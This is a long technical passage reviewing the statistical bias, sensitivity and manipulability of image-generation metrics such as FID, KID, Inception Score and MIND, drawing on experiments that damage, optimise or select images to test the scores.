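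Bias probably does not explain why some recent generators get a better FID than ImageNet's validation photographs. The validation set has 50,000 photographs, as many images as researchers usually generate, so bias should raise its score of 1.68 about as much as it raises the generators' scores.

### Why error bars do not reveal the bias

Generating several sets of images and comparing their FIDs does not reveal the problem, because the FID varies very little between sets. Chong and Forsyth computed the FID of BigGAN, a large GAN trained on ImageNet, 50 times with 50,000 images each. The average was 9.94 and the standard deviation 0.06. In a simulation with 5,000 Gaussian features, 100,000 samples and a true FID of 5, *Sample-Optimal Estimation* obtained an average FID of 37.86 with a standard deviation of 0.014.

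The scores agree so closely because the bias is a sum of millions of small squared errors. Each error changes from one sample to the next, but their total hardly does. In the paper's Gaussian setting, when there are more samples than features, the bias can scale as d²/n while the standard deviation scales only as the square root of d/n. A narrow error bar therefore means that another sample would give nearly the same score, which can still be far from the true FID.

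No cleverer formula can remove the bias completely. Bińkowski and colleagues prove this with a mixture of two distributions. Suppose a share α of a generator's values comes from N(0, 4) and the rest from N(0, 1). The mixture has mean 0 and variance 1 + 3α, so its FID from N(0, 1) is

2 + 3α − 2√(1 + 3α)

Suppose we estimate FID, by any method, from n values, each drawn from N(0, 4) with probability α and from N(0, 1) with probability 1 − α. The method's average result is a sum over all the ways the n values can divide between the two sources. Each way contributes a constant times a product of n factors, each either α or 1 − α, so the sum is a polynomial in α. The true FID contains the square root of 1 + 3α, which is not a polynomial, so the average result cannot equal the true FID for every α. The proof does not rule out an estimator that is unbiased for Gaussians alone. It also does not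 rule out one with a very small bias, since polynomials can approximate a square root closely, and Chong and Forsyth rely on this to defend their own correction.

### KID's unbiased estimate

KID avoids the difficulty because it is made up of averages over pairs of images, with no square root. Bińkowski and colleagues estimate it as

KID ≈ mean of k(gᵢ, gⱼ) over i ≠ j + mean of k(rᵢ, rⱼ) over i ≠ j − 2 × mean of k(gᵢ, rⱼ) over all i and j

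where the g are the features of the generated images, the r those of the real ones, and k is the cubic kernel. The condition i ≠ j leaves out each image's similarity to itself. Every remaining pair consists of two independent images, just as in the definition, so each of the three means is correct on average at any sample size. Including the self-comparisons would inflate the similarity within each set and bring back an upward bias.

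When comparisons of an image with itself are left out, the KID estimate can be negative, although the true KID cannot. Suppose there is one feature, and both sets consist of the values −1 and 1. The kernel (ab + 1)³ gives 0 for the pair −1 and 1, and 8 for two equal values. Without self-comparisons, the mean within each set is 0. The mean between the sets is 4, so the estimate is −8. Large independent samples give values much closer to zero. For two sets of 2,500 real photographs, Chen obtained 0.000095 with CIFAR-10 and −0.000057 with Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller dataset with 200 classes. A slightly negative KID means only that the sample shows no difference, and rounding such values up to zero would make the average too high.

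The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of images, so Bińkowski and colleagues recommend computing KID on small subsets and averaging the results. In their experiments, they used 100 subsets of 1,000 images each. The average is unbiased because each subset's KID estimate is unbiased. Averaging FID over small subsets would keep the large bias of a small subset.

Bińkowski and colleagues compared CIFAR-10's training images with its test images, which should have practically the same distribution. Their KID estimate was essentially zero at 2,000 images, while their FID estimate was still about 8.1 and falling at 10,000.

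### Unbiased does not mean sensitive

An estimate can be right on average and still too noisy to reveal a real difference. Chen measured this with permutation tests, which pool the two sets of images, reassign the images to the sets at random many times, and recompute the score each time. If the original score is higher than about 95% of the reshuffled ones, the result counts as a difference. FID's bias matters little here because it also affects the reshuffled scores. The power of a test is the share of experiments in which it detects a difference that exists. A test whose result didn't depend on the data would still have a power of about 0.05, from false alarms.

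Chen drew 100 samples from a Gaussian with 100 features and 100 more from a copy shrunk towards its mean. For shrinkages from 5% to 25%, KID's power to detect the difference stayed below 0.25. With 1,000 samples and a shrinkage of 5%, KID's power was 0.083 and FID's was 0.75.

The formula for KID explains why. If the features are uncorrelated with mean 0 and variance 1, shrinking them by 5% changes neither the means nor the average products of three features. Among the 10,000 average products of two features, only the 100 squares change, each by 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975. KID averages the squared changes over all 10,000 products and multiplies by 3, so the true KID is only 3 × 100 × 0.0975² / 10,000, or about 0.0003. With 100 samples in each set, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.009, 30 times the true KID, mostly from chance differences between the sample means. With 1,000 samples,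 the standard deviation is still three times the true KID.

The samples contain enough information to detect the shrinkage. Another kernel test in Chen's comparison, which also uses the difference between the similarities within the two sets, had a power of 0.993 with 100 samples at the same 5% significance level. A permutation test does not help much if its score barely changes when the fault is present.

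KID does better with other faults. Chen also tested sets of 200 real CIFAR-10 images, with their Inception features reduced to 128 dimensions:

| Change to one set | Power of KID | Power of FID |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shift along the main direction of variation | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| Two of the ten classes missing | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Noise added to the features | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Shrinkage of 5% | 0.06 | 0.08 |

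Two hundred images can be enough to detect that a fifth of the classes are missing, but neither score detects a uniform 5% loss of variation within and between classes.

### Inception Score in ten groups

IS is biased in the opposite direction. A small sample makes the average class probabilities look more uneven than they are, so their entropy, H(y), and the score are both too low on average. Chong and Forsyth show that this bias also depends on the generator.

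The standard procedure makes the small-sample bias of IS worse. Researchers usually generate 50,000 images, split them into ten groups of 5,000, compute IS for each group, and report the mean and standard deviation. Barratt and Sharma object that 5,000 images, an average of five per class, are too few to estimate the frequencies of 1,000 classes. If the classifier is certain about every image, the logarithm of IS is too low by about (K − 1)/(2N) for K classes and N images. With 1,000 classes, this lowers the score by about 10% at 5,000 images and about 1% at 50,000. The error is smaller if the classifier is unsure or the images cover fewer classes.

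The number of groups can therefore change the result even when the images stay the same. In Barratt and Sharma's test, a set of 50,000 images scored 9.91 as one group and 9.81 when split into 20 groups. That difference is small, but the effect grows as the groups shrink. With one image in each group, the score is exactly 1, because each image's class probabilities equal the group average.

Barratt and Sharma propose computing the average class probabilities once, from all the images, and leaving out the exponential. The mean divergence then no longer depends on how the images are arbitrarily grouped, though a bias remains from having only 50,000 images. IS is also noisy. When Chong and Forsyth computed BigGAN's IS 50 times on 5,000 images, the scores averaged 93 with a standard deviation of 2.1.

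### Extrapolating to unlimited images

Since the bias of FID is roughly proportional to 1/n, one can estimate and subtract it. Suppose a generator has an FID of 5.0 with 25,000 images and 4.5 with 50,000. Doubling the sample halved the bias and lowered the score by 0.5, so the remaining bias should also be 0.5 and the FID with unlimited images about 4.0.

Chong and Forsyth use more points to reduce the noise. They generate 50,000 images, compute FID on 15 random subsets of between 5,000 and 50,000, plot the scores against 1/n, and fit a straight line. The line's value at 1/n = 0 is their estimate, which they call FID∞. To check the method, they used 50,000 images to predict the FID at 100,000, then computed the actual value. The predictions were close for several GANs. They also found that spacing the generator's random inputs more evenly reduced the noise. IS can be extrapolated in the same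 way.

*Sample-Optimal Estimation* tested this method and two newer ones on its seven ImageNet generators. VALE fits a curve with a 1/n² term, or further terms, and gives less weight to the noisier points. RTD uses some of the images for a rough estimate of the covariance, then uses the rest to estimate the terms of a series that corrects it. The average errors were as follows, taking RTD's result on 300,000 images as the true value:

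| Method | 10,000 images | 20,000 images | 50,000 images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain FID | 3.588 | 1.724 | 0.629 |
| Chong and Forsyth's extrapolation | 0.211 | 0.159 | 0.135 |
| VALE with a 1/n² term | 0.137 | 0.107 | 0.105 |
| RTD | 101.592 | 0.490 | 0.079 |

RTD is the most accurate method with 50,000 images but is useless with 10,000. The order of the methods at 50,000 is the same whether RTD or Chong and Forsyth's method supplies the true value, so RTD's lead there does not depend on taking RTD as the truth. VALE with 10,000 images is about as accurate as the older extrapolation with 50,000.

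All of these methods need many more images than features. In the simulation with 5,000 features and a true FID of 5, straight-line extrapolation overshot to −9.13, which is impossible for a squared distance. The curve with a 1/n² term gave 6.92, and RTD gave 4.90.

The straight-line fit in 1/n also fails in practice below 2,048 images. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) evaluates medical images for small demographic groups with a variant of FID that also uses 2,048 features. Near the actual group sizes, the score changed with 1/n about three times as steeply as the fitted line. Extrapolating from 150 images closed only 36% of the gap to the score from the full sample, so the paper uses the corrected values only as a secondary check. The limited number of real images contributed more to the bias than the limited number of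 generated ones, and generating more images cannot remove the bias that comes from having too few real ones.

### MIND

Berthet and colleagues' Monge Inception Distance (MIND) compares images without estimating a covariance matrix. It projects every image onto a random direction in feature space, which turns each image into a single number. It then sorts the numbers for the generated images and those for the real images, pairs them in order, and averages the squared gaps. If three generated images give 4, 1 and 2 and three real ones give 5, 3 and 1, the sorted pairs are 1 and 1, 2 and 3, and 4 and 5, and the average squared gap is 2/3. MIND averages this result over many directions (100 to 1,000 were enough in the tests) and multiplies it by about 6,000 to match FID's scale. The pairing is the same as in Fréchet's one-dimensional distance, but MIND applies it to the sample instead of to fitted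 Gaussians. With unlimited images and directions, MIND is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

The tests used a diffusion model trained on ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels. With 5,000 images, MIND reliably separated generated images from real ones, while FID needed more than 10,000. During training, MIND on 5,000 images closely followed FID on 50,000. Berthet and colleagues consider even 1,000 or 2,000 images informative for quick checks. At 5,000 images, MIND was over 100 times faster to compute than FID.

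MIND's advantage over kernel distances is less clear. MIND did about as well as an MMD with a Gaussian kernel at putting five stages of training in the right order, and the two were equally good at ranking degrees of image damage with 5,000 images or more. In Chen's test with 200 images and a 5% shrinkage, MIND's power was 0.18, which was better than KID's or FID's but still poor. MIND is also biased. Squared gaps cannot be negative, so two samples from the same distribution get a score above zero, and comparisons still require equal numbers of images.

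### What 200, 2,000 or 50,000 images can support

An FID computed from 200 images is almost useless by itself as a measure of quality. Even with 512 images, Chen obtained an FID of 58.6 between two sets of real ImageNet photographs. A permutation test using KID, or FID on a reduced set of features, is more useful. A positive result is good evidence of a difference, such as a shift in content or missing classes, but a negative result does not establish that the generator is good, because both scores can easily miss a moderate loss of diversity.

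With 2,000 images, KID is a reasonable choice for comparing generators if the researcher also reports how much it varies across subsets. MIND can help developers tell whether a model is still improving. A good generator's plain FID score is still mostly bias at this sample size, and 2,000 images are too few to extrapolate FID reliably. If only the real images are limited to 2,000, KID can use additional generated images without becoming biased, but the small reference set still limits its precision.

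With 50,000 images and a large, fixed reference set, plain FID can rank good generators that differ by half a unit or more. For smaller gaps, or to measure how far a generator is from the reference, an extrapolated FID or RTD is better. If two generators are only 0.05 apart on these measures, it is sensible to call them tied, because even RTD has an average error of about 0.08 at this sample size.

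## Experiments that damage real images by known amounts

A large sample makes FID and KID repeatable, but it doesn't ensure that they worsen when the images do. One way to check is to damage real photographs by increasing amounts, for example by blurring them, and compute the score at each step against a clean reference set. The researcher already knows which images are more damaged, so the test needs no human raters. A score that worsens at every step is called monotonic.

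Chen shrank the features by 5% after Inception-v3 had processed the images, so that experiment tested only the formulas. Damaging the images also tests the network, because if the features hardly change, no formula applied to them can detect the damage.

Scores also vary between undamaged sets, so a small rise may be due to chance. *The limits of reconstruction fidelity and evaluation in medical image synthesis* (2026) measures how much damage raises each set's FID, and counts the damage as detected only if the typical rise is larger than 95% of the chance deviations between undamaged sets.

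A good result shows that the score responds to one kind of damage at the strengths tested. It is much weaker evidence that the score responds to a trained generator's own errors, which may well include a hand with six fingers but rarely include black rectangles scattered over a face.

### Noise, blur and foreign images

Heusel and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they introduced FID. They computed the reference means and covariances from all of CelebA, then damaged 50,000 of its faces in six ways, at three strengths each:

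| Damage | Strengths |
| --- | --- |
| Gaussian noise | Noise makes up 25%, 50% or 75% of each pixel's value |
| Gaussian blur | Standard deviation of 1, 2 or 4 |
| Black rectangles | Five per image in random places, each 25%, 50% or 75% of the image's size |
| Swirl | The centre of the image turns by 1, 2 or 4 radians |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 10%, 20% or 30% of pixels become black or white |
| Foreign images | ImageNet photographs replace 25%, 50% or 75% of the faces |

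Most of these distortions are severe, though the swirl is quite local. By Heusel and colleagues' formula, the rotation ten pixels from the centre is about 6% of the rotation at the centre.

FID rose at every step for all six kinds of damage. To compare IS with FID, Heusel and colleagues subtracted IS from its maximum, so that the result should also rise with damage. Instead it fluctuated, stayed flat or, in the worst case, fell, which means that IS rose as the images got worse. This is expected when the damage consists of mixing ImageNet photographs into a set of faces, because the photographs should make the classifier's predictions both more confident and more varied.

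The design favours FID somewhat. The undamaged faces come from the reference set, so FID starts near its minimum of zero and the first level of damage can hardly lower it. IS has no reference set, so nothing guarantees that clean faces get the best score. The later steps are a fairer test, and FID kept rising with the damage there too.

Bińkowski and colleagues repeated the experiment a year later with KID added. They damaged CelebA's 160,000 training images and compared them with 20,000 held-out ones, and did the same with CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. KID rose with the damage much as FID did. IS worsened steadily for more of the six kinds of damage than Heusel and colleagues had reported. Bińkowski and colleagues concluded that the erratic behaviour of IS may depend heavily on the exact set-up, and they left the cause to future work.

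Differences in cropping, resizing or the code that applied the damage may explain the improvement. The new reference set cannot, because IS does not use one. The larger number of damaged faces is an unconvincing explanation, because the small-sample bias of IS is already slight at 50,000 images scored as one group. The replication weakens the claim that IS responds erratically to visible damage, but it doesn't affect the mathematical objections to IS. The replication's plots rescale every score to run from 0 to 1, so they show whether each score followed the order of the damage steps but not how much it changed.

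Milder damage can give equally clear results. *M3-Score* added noise and blur to 500 real brain scans, and its weakest noise had a standard deviation of only 0.01. KID ranked all seven noise levels and all five blur levels in order of severity, and FID did so for blur.

### Random tokens in a compressed image

A different kind of damage produced the opposite result. In *Rethinking FID* (2024), Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues damaged images with a VQGAN, a network that compresses an image into a grid of tokens and can turn the grid back into an image. Each token describes part of the image and comes from a fixed list of codes. The researchers compressed each image, gave each token a probability p of being replaced by a random one, and decoded the result, so a higher p meant more damage.

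The images came from Muse, a text-to-image generator, and the reference set was 30,000 COCO photographs. With p at 0.2, about one token in five was random and the images were visibly worse, yet FID improved from 21.40 to 18.02. CMMD, the paper's proposed replacement for FID, worsened from 0.721 to 1.190. Jayasumana and colleagues found the same pattern with images from Stable Diffusion, and FID also performed poorly when they damaged the COCO photographs themselves. They resized all the images carefully to rule out a known source of error in FID.

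Their explanation is that Inception-v3's training did not include extremely distorted copies of the photographs, so the network was not trained to ignore heavy blur or pixel noise, and its features change when these appear. Random tokens have a different effect because the decoder tends to turn each one into a plausible bit of texture or edge in the wrong place.

Jia, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions*, give two reasons why classifier features could miss such faults. Training a network to recognise objects encourages it to ignore changes in texture and sharpness, and the pooling layer then discards much of the information about where things are. The pooling argument fits the VQGAN result better, since FID does respond to a loss of sharpness. Jia and colleagues also damaged 1,000 images at ten levels, partly by shuffling image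 blocks, which would be a good test of the pooling argument. But they plotted only their own metric, so the experiment gives no evidence about FID or KID.

Insensitive features would explain why FID stays flat when images are damaged, but not why it improves. FID falls only if the damage moves the features closer to those of the reference set. This can happen when the images start some distance away, as Muse's did. Suppose a feature has the same mean in real and generated images, but a standard deviation of 1 in the real ones and 0.8 in the generated ones. FID is then (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04. If damage adds independent variation with a standard deviation of 0.6, the generated images' standard deviation becomes √(0.64 + 0.36) = 1, and FID drops to zero. The same damage to the real images would raise their standard deviation to about 1.17 and their FID from 0 to about 0.03.

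A similar lack of variety in Muse's images may partly explain why FID improved, but it can't be the whole explanation, because FID also improved over the first few levels of damage to the COCO photographs. Unaltered photographs have an FID of zero from themselves, so the photographs must already have been altered when FID began to improve. Compression by the VQGAN loses detail even when no tokens are changed, and random tokens may restore some of the missing texture, though nobody has established that this happened.

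### Faces under six feature extractors

Researchers can also keep the damage the same and change the feature extractor. *F?D* (Kabra and Balakrishnan, 2023) did this with faces. The researchers generated 1,427 faces with light skin and short hair, and without hats, glasses, make-up, facial hair or frowns. They edited each face to change one attribute at a time, for example by adding a hat or wrinkles. They then combined the originals and edited copies into pairs of sets in which the share of faces with a given attribute, such as a hat, differed by between 0 and 100%, and computed the Fréchet distance between the two sets.

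A separate experiment used real FFHQ photographs with a single region blurred, such as the eyes or the hair. The blur had a standard deviation of 100 pixels in an image 512 pixels wide, enough to turn an eye into a smear of colour.

| Feature extractor | What it learned from | Strong response | Weak response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet photographs with class labels | Hats | Skin texture, face shape, frowns, blurred eyes |
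| SwAV | ImageNet photographs without labels | Hats | Skin texture, face shape, frowns, blurred eyes, nose and mouth |
| CLIP | Images with captions | Every attribute and blurred region tested | None reported |
| FairFace | Faces labelled by race, age and gender | Skin tone, hair length | Blurred eyes, nose and mouth |
| SwAV-FFHQ | FFHQ faces without labels | Skin tone | Blurred eyes, nose, mouth and hair |
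| Identity network | Faces labelled by person | Skin tone, blurred eyes, nose and mouth | Hair length, blurred hair |

A face generator that consistently ruined the eyes could therefore get a good FID. The study didn't test KID, but KID uses the same Inception features, so it probably has much the same weakness. ImageNet's classes include several kinds of hat but no faces, which may partly explain why the Inception features reacted most to hats. The choice of training photographs seems to matter as well, because SwAV never used the class labels and still reacted most to hats.

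The training task also makes a difference. FairFace learned to classify gender, which is correlated with hair length, whereas a network that identifies people has to recognise them after a haircut. This explanation is Kabra and Balakrishnan's speculation, but it fits the results. They warn that a network trained on faces may not respond to everything that matters in a face, and they recommend large image-and-text models such as CLIP over models trained on ImageNet.

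These differences can change which generator scores better. With Inception features, StyleGAN2, a GAN, had a Fréchet distance of 3.1 from FFHQ, and a latent diffusion model had 10.0. With the identity network, the diffusion model was closer to FFHQ, at 6.9, while StyleGAN2 was at 17.8. Kabra and Balakrishnan suggest that the diffusion model may produce a wider range of individuals.

The Fréchet formula can also understate an attribute's effect. As the share of faces with hats moved towards 100% in one set and zero in the other, the sets' means grew further apart, but the faces within each set became more alike and the covariance term fell. As a result, the total distance rises less than the difference in means alone would suggest.

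Editing a face to add glasses also made the skin more wrinkled, and adding wrinkles made the eyes squint, because these traits often occur together in the photographs the editing models learned from. The attribute tests used only 1,000 images per set, too few for an accurate FID, although the sample size was the same throughout. The six networks also differ in architecture and number of features, so training may not explain every difference between them. These problems don't seriously weaken the result for blurred eyes, which used real photographs without edited attributes.

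### Why the tests disagree

Heusel and colleagues' result is compatible with the VQGAN result. Blur and pixel noise usually change Inception features a lot, while misplaced but plausible texture may change them little or in a misleading direction. The experiments also started with different images, since Heusel and colleagues damaged images from the reference set and the main VQGAN experiment damaged a generator's output.

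In *APEX*, Gallegati, Bianchini and colleagues (2026) damaged images in two ways, each at five strengths. They applied noise, blur, reduced resolution, JPEG compression and colour shifts, and they randomly replaced parts of the images' compressed representation in Stable Diffusion. Five of their six datasets contained real images, including faces, satellite pictures and chest X-rays, and the sixth contained AI-generated images. They counted damage as detected if the average score exceeded 95% of the scores between clean subsets of 1,000 images.

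FID detected 87.2% of the 180 combinations and KID 89.4%, compared with 96.7% for CMMD. FID's rate ranged from 73% on COCO to 97% on chest X-rays. Sample size may partly explain this range, because two clean sets of 1,000 COCO images had an FID of about 59, against 17 for the X-rays, and damage counted as detected only if it raised the score above that level. The response to changes in the compressed representation also varied between datasets, so the VQGAN result does not mean that FID always improves under such damage.

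Even the mildest noise in Heusel and colleagues' experiment replaced a quarter of each pixel's value, which should change almost any score that depends on the pixels. Modern generators differ in much subtler ways, so a test with only three levels of heavy noise cannot show whether FID would distinguish two good ones.

Gallegati and colleagues also asked people to rate how different each damaged image looked from its original. Across 150 combinations of dataset, damage and strength, the rank correlation with these ratings was 0.847 for FID and 0.807 for KID, where 1 means identical rankings. They then took images from ten generators, grouped them by generator and by human quality rating, and scored each group against real COCO photographs. The correlations dropped to 0.371 for FID and 0.126 for KID, neither of which was statistically distinguishable from zero.

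The generators' errors may not be the only cause of that drop. A damaged photograph keeps the subject of its original, but a generated picture can also differ from the COCO photographs in subject and style, and both differences affect the score. Errors and these differences also occur together when a developer compares text-to-image generators, so good results on damaged photographs are weak evidence that FID or KID will rank those generators as people would.

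## Images built to score well without looking real

Damaging real photographs tests whether a score gets worse when the images do. Researchers have also done the opposite, starting with images that are clearly not good photographs and trying to make them score well.

This is possible because Inception-v3 is differentiable. For any output of the network, a researcher can calculate, for every pixel at once, how much the output would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. The list of these sensitivities is the gradient. Training normally uses gradients to adjust a network's weights, but here the researcher keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels. The researcher changes each pixel's brightness slightly in the direction that improves the score, recomputes the gradient, and repeats. Images altered this way to get a chosen output from a network are called adversarial examples.

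Even one set of images that scores well without looking real proves that a good score is not sufficient evidence of good images. It does not prove that ordinary generators get good scores the same way. GANs and diffusion models normally train without any gradient from IS or FID, so their training does not particularly push them toward the odd pixel patterns that this method finds.

### A nearly perfect Inception Score

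Salimans and colleagues warned when they introduced IS that optimising it directly would lead to adversarial examples. Barratt and Sharma showed how easily this happens. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Take a starting image and one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.
2. Compute the gradient of that class's probability with respect to every pixel.
3. Add 0.001 to each pixel where the gradient is positive and subtract 0.001 where it is negative. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to 100 times, then output the image.
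4. Take a new starting image and the next class, returning to the first class after the thousandth.

The algorithm targets each class in turn, so the classes are equally frequent, and raises the predicted probability of the target class until each prediction is almost certain. A perfect IS of 1,000 requires equally frequent classes and completely certain predictions. Starting from random pixels, the algorithm reached 986.10.

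Barratt and Sharma then altered images from a GAN trained on CIFAR-10 and reached an Inception Score of 900.15. The altered images looked no more natural than the originals. By comparison, ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs scored 232 in Yang and colleagues' evaluation.

Barratt and Sharma also warn about indirect optimisation. A developer who stops training when IS peaks, or chooses an architecture for its higher IS, is also selecting for the score. They expect this to favour adversarial examples too, but think the effect would become significant only if researchers kept optimising IS for a long time. They did not test this prediction.

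### Visual noise with a better FID than photographs

FID depends on the whole set of images, so lowering it requires adjusting many images together. Chen started with 512 images of noise, each 64 × 64 pixels, and adjusted them until the mean and covariance of their Inception features came close to those of an ImageNet reference set. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, while 512 held-out ImageNet photographs scored 58.6 against the same reference. When Chen repeated the experiment with CIFAR-10, the noise scored 31.1 and the real images 76.0.

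The photographs score so badly because FID's finite-sample bias is large with only 512 images. This bias affected the noise much less because Chen fitted the noise to the photographs in the reference set, including features they had only by chance.

The comparison therefore overstates how well the noise does. Even if the noise had matched the reference photographs' mean and covariance perfectly, it would only tie with them when both were scored against a fresh set of photographs, because FID depends only on the mean and covariance. A tie would still be a serious failure for a measure of image quality.

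KID did not separate the two sets either, although Chen had optimised only the mean and covariance. The estimate was −0.000052 for the noise and 0.0000086 for the held-out photographs, both practically zero. ZID, a measure Chen designed to compare similarities within each set at several scales, uses the same Inception features but gave the noise 17.2 and the photographs 0.86, where higher means further from the reference. In this experiment, the features therefore contained enough information to distinguish the sets, but the FID and KID formulas did not capture it.

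Chen also repeated the test with two clusters of artificial features, this time giving 2,500 vectors exactly the mean and covariance of the 2,500 real images in the reference set. The clusters and a second set of real features then got these scores against the reference:

| Dataset | Set compared with the reference | FID | KID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | Other real images | 19.5 | 0.000095 |
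| CIFAR-10 | Two artificial clusters | 0.003 | −0.00032 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Other real images | 25.9 | −0.000057 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Two artificial clusters | 0.002 | −0.00034 |

There are more vectors than features, so the covariance matrices are not singular and singularity cannot explain the result. The clusters have a negative KID because they match the reference sample more closely than an independent sample would.

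Changing the feature extractor did not stop randomly drawn vectors from scoring better than real images. Chen fitted a Gaussian to the reference features, reduced to 128 dimensions, and drew 2,500 vectors from it. With Inception features of CIFAR-10, these vectors had an FID of 1.16, compared with 2.52 for real images. With features from DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, the distances were 33.9 and 76.5. In both cases the Gaussian's score is a little under half that of real images, which is roughly what one would expect from sampling error. A comparison of two independent sets of real images includes sampling error from both sets, whereas vectors drawn from a Gaussian fitted to the reference add only their own.

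### Four thousand copies of one picture

Berthet and colleagues lowered FID without visibly changing the images. They started with 4,096 copies of one picture and gave each copy a target in feature space. The targets lie in pairs on opposite sides of the real images' mean, with one pair for each of the 2,048 principal axes of variation.

A two-dimensional example shows why this works, where the real features have a variance of 4 along one axis and 1 along the other, for a total of 5. The four targets all lie √5 from the mean, two on each axis. The pair on the first axis has four fifths of the weight, and the pair on the second has one fifth. The variance is then 4/5 × 5 = 4 along the first axis and 1/5 × 5 = 1 along the second. The targets have the same mean and covariance as the real features, so their FID is zero.

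Berthet and colleagues adjusted the pixels of each copy to bring its features close to its target. The changes were not visible to the eye, but the FID fell to 11.2% of its starting value. An MMD with a Gaussian kernel fell to 12.2%. In principle, this distance is zero only when two distributions are identical, but it can still be small when they are very different. MIND fell less, to 31.1%.

These percentages measure only relative improvement. A set of identical images starts with a very high FID, and a ninth of that may still be poor by the standards of modern generators. Even so, the FID improved about ninefold while all 4,096 images would have looked the same to a viewer.

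### Selecting images by their predicted class

In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) lowered FID without changing any pixels. They suspected that FID depends largely on which ImageNet classes Inception-v3 detects, because only one simple layer separates its 2,048 features from the class values.

"The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance" begins by measuring which parts of an image influence FID. It adds one face to a set of 49,999 generated by StyleGAN2, then computes the gradient of FID with respect to the Inception network's responses at each position in the added image. On average, FID is most sensitive to regions outside the face. These are typically the regions that led the network to its most probable class, such as bow tie, seat belt or graduation cap.

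If so, matching the classes should be enough to improve the score. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues assigned each of 50,000 real images to its most probable class and counted the images in each class. They then generated images one at a time, keeping each only if its class had not yet reached the real count. If 900 of the real faces were classified as "bow tie", the selected set would also contain exactly 900 images classified that way. Matching every count took 800,000 to 1.5 million generated images, depending on the dataset, and lowered FID by 10% to 13%.

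A second procedure used more than the top class. It had three steps:

1. Generate 250,000 candidate images and give each a weight.
2. Adjust the weights by gradient descent to minimise the FID between the real images and the weighted candidates.
3. Draw 50,000 images from the candidates, with repeats allowed, using the weights as probabilities.

The generator itself did not change. To check whether the selected images were really better, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues also computed the Fréchet distance with CLIP features, which played no part in the selection:

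| Generated images | FID, random | FID, selected | CLIP distance, random | CLIP distance, selected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FFHQ faces | 5.63 | 1.82 | 2.90 | 2.78 |
| LSUN cats | 8.35 | 3.05 | 8.95 | 7.98 |
| LSUN cars | 5.75 | 2.11 | 7.76 | 7.33 |
| LSUN places | 13.05 | 3.59 | 16.36 | 14.54 |
| AFHQ dogs | 10.58 | 5.92 | 4.23 | 4.04 |

FID fell by 44% to 73%, but the CLIP distance fell only 4% to 11%. Some of the improvement may be real, particularly for cats and places, but most of it is not visible. Clear flaws seemed equally common in the faces with the highest weights and those with the lowest. KID improved just as misleadingly, although the procedure did not optimise it.

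Another version of the experiment supports the explanation based on classes. When the weights matched only each image's ten most probable classes, ignoring their probabilities, the FID for faces still dropped steeply. Matching classes from the middle of the ranking had much less effect.

All of these images came from an ordinary generator, so a trained model could plausibly get a similar advantage by accident. This is most likely in GANs whose discriminator uses a network trained on ImageNet, because the discriminator may push the generator to reproduce ImageNet-like details. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues examined one of these GANs, Projected FastGAN, on faces. Its FID was better than StyleGAN2's (4.71 versus 5.63), but its CLIP distance was worse (4.87 versus 2.90), and its faces were visibly more distorted. Projected FastGAN's developers had also found in a human preference study that its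 faces tended to be worse and less varied than StyleGAN2's.

The two GANs also differ in architecture, so this comparison does not isolate the cause. But it shows that a GAN can get a better FID while producing worse faces, even when nobody tried to manipulate the score. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues advise developers to pre-train the discriminator on a task unrelated to ImageNet classification, or at least to confirm any gain in FID with features from a network such as CLIP. They still consider FID reliable for detecting failed training and for following a single training run. FID is most likely to mislead when the generators being compared differ substantially in architecture or training.

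### Training a generator on the Fréchet distance

A developer can also make the score itself the training objective. Every term in the FID formula is differentiable, but a reliable estimate needs tens of thousands of images, and computing gradients through all of them at every training step is impractical. Yang and colleagues avoided this in April 2026 by keeping running averages of the generated images' features and the products of those features. At each step the generator makes 1,024 images, and each running average becomes 0.999 times its old value plus 0.001 times the average for the new images. The FID estimate reflects many recent images, but the gradient passes only through the latest 1,024.

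Yang and colleagues applied this method to generators that others had trained on ImageNet. One was pMF-B, which produces an image in a single pass through the network. Its FID improved from 3.31 to 0.81. When they left out the running averages and used only the latest 1,024 images, FID worsened to 3.84. The best FID among all their models was 0.72.

Vashist and colleagues computed an FID of 0.85 for 50,000 real photographs drawn at random from ImageNet's training set, with the full training set as the reference. Some generators score slightly lower, possibly because of differences in evaluation code. By this measure, a generator with an FID of 0.72 is practically indistinguishable from the training photographs, so its score has almost no room to improve.

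To find out whether the images had improved, Yang and colleagues computed Fréchet distances with six feature extractors, including Inception-v3, CLIP and DINOv2. They divided each distance by that of ImageNet's validation photographs, so a ratio of 1 means as close to the training photographs as the validation photographs are. They also tried training on other features, including those of SigLIP, which learned from images and captions, and MAE, which learned to fill in hidden parts of images. For pMF-B the results were:

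| Features used for the extra training | FID | CLIP ratio | Average of six ratios |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original generator) | 3.31 | 23.30 | 13.70 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.81 | 21.07 | 10.81 |
| SigLIP | 7.71 | 10.84 | 5.85 |
| SigLIP, Inception-v3 and MAE | 0.94 | 9.81 | 4.20 |

Training on Inception features cut FID by three quarters but the CLIP ratio by only a tenth. Yang and colleagues judged the resulting images better than the original generator's, but not the best they had made. Training on SigLIP features more than doubled FID, but it improved the CLIP ratio and gave objects better structure. SigLIP and CLIP learned from similar data, so the better CLIP ratio is not fully independent evidence, but the average over six extractors also improved.

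Training another generator, JiT-B, on Inception features worsened the broader measure, the average ratio. JiT-B normally builds an image in 50 steps, and Yang and colleagues trained it to do so in one. FID improved from 3.71 to 0.76, but the average ratio rose from 15.65 to 22.48. The change to one step cannot be the main reason for that rise, because a one-step version trained on SigLIP, Inception-v3 and MAE features together had an average ratio of 5.53.

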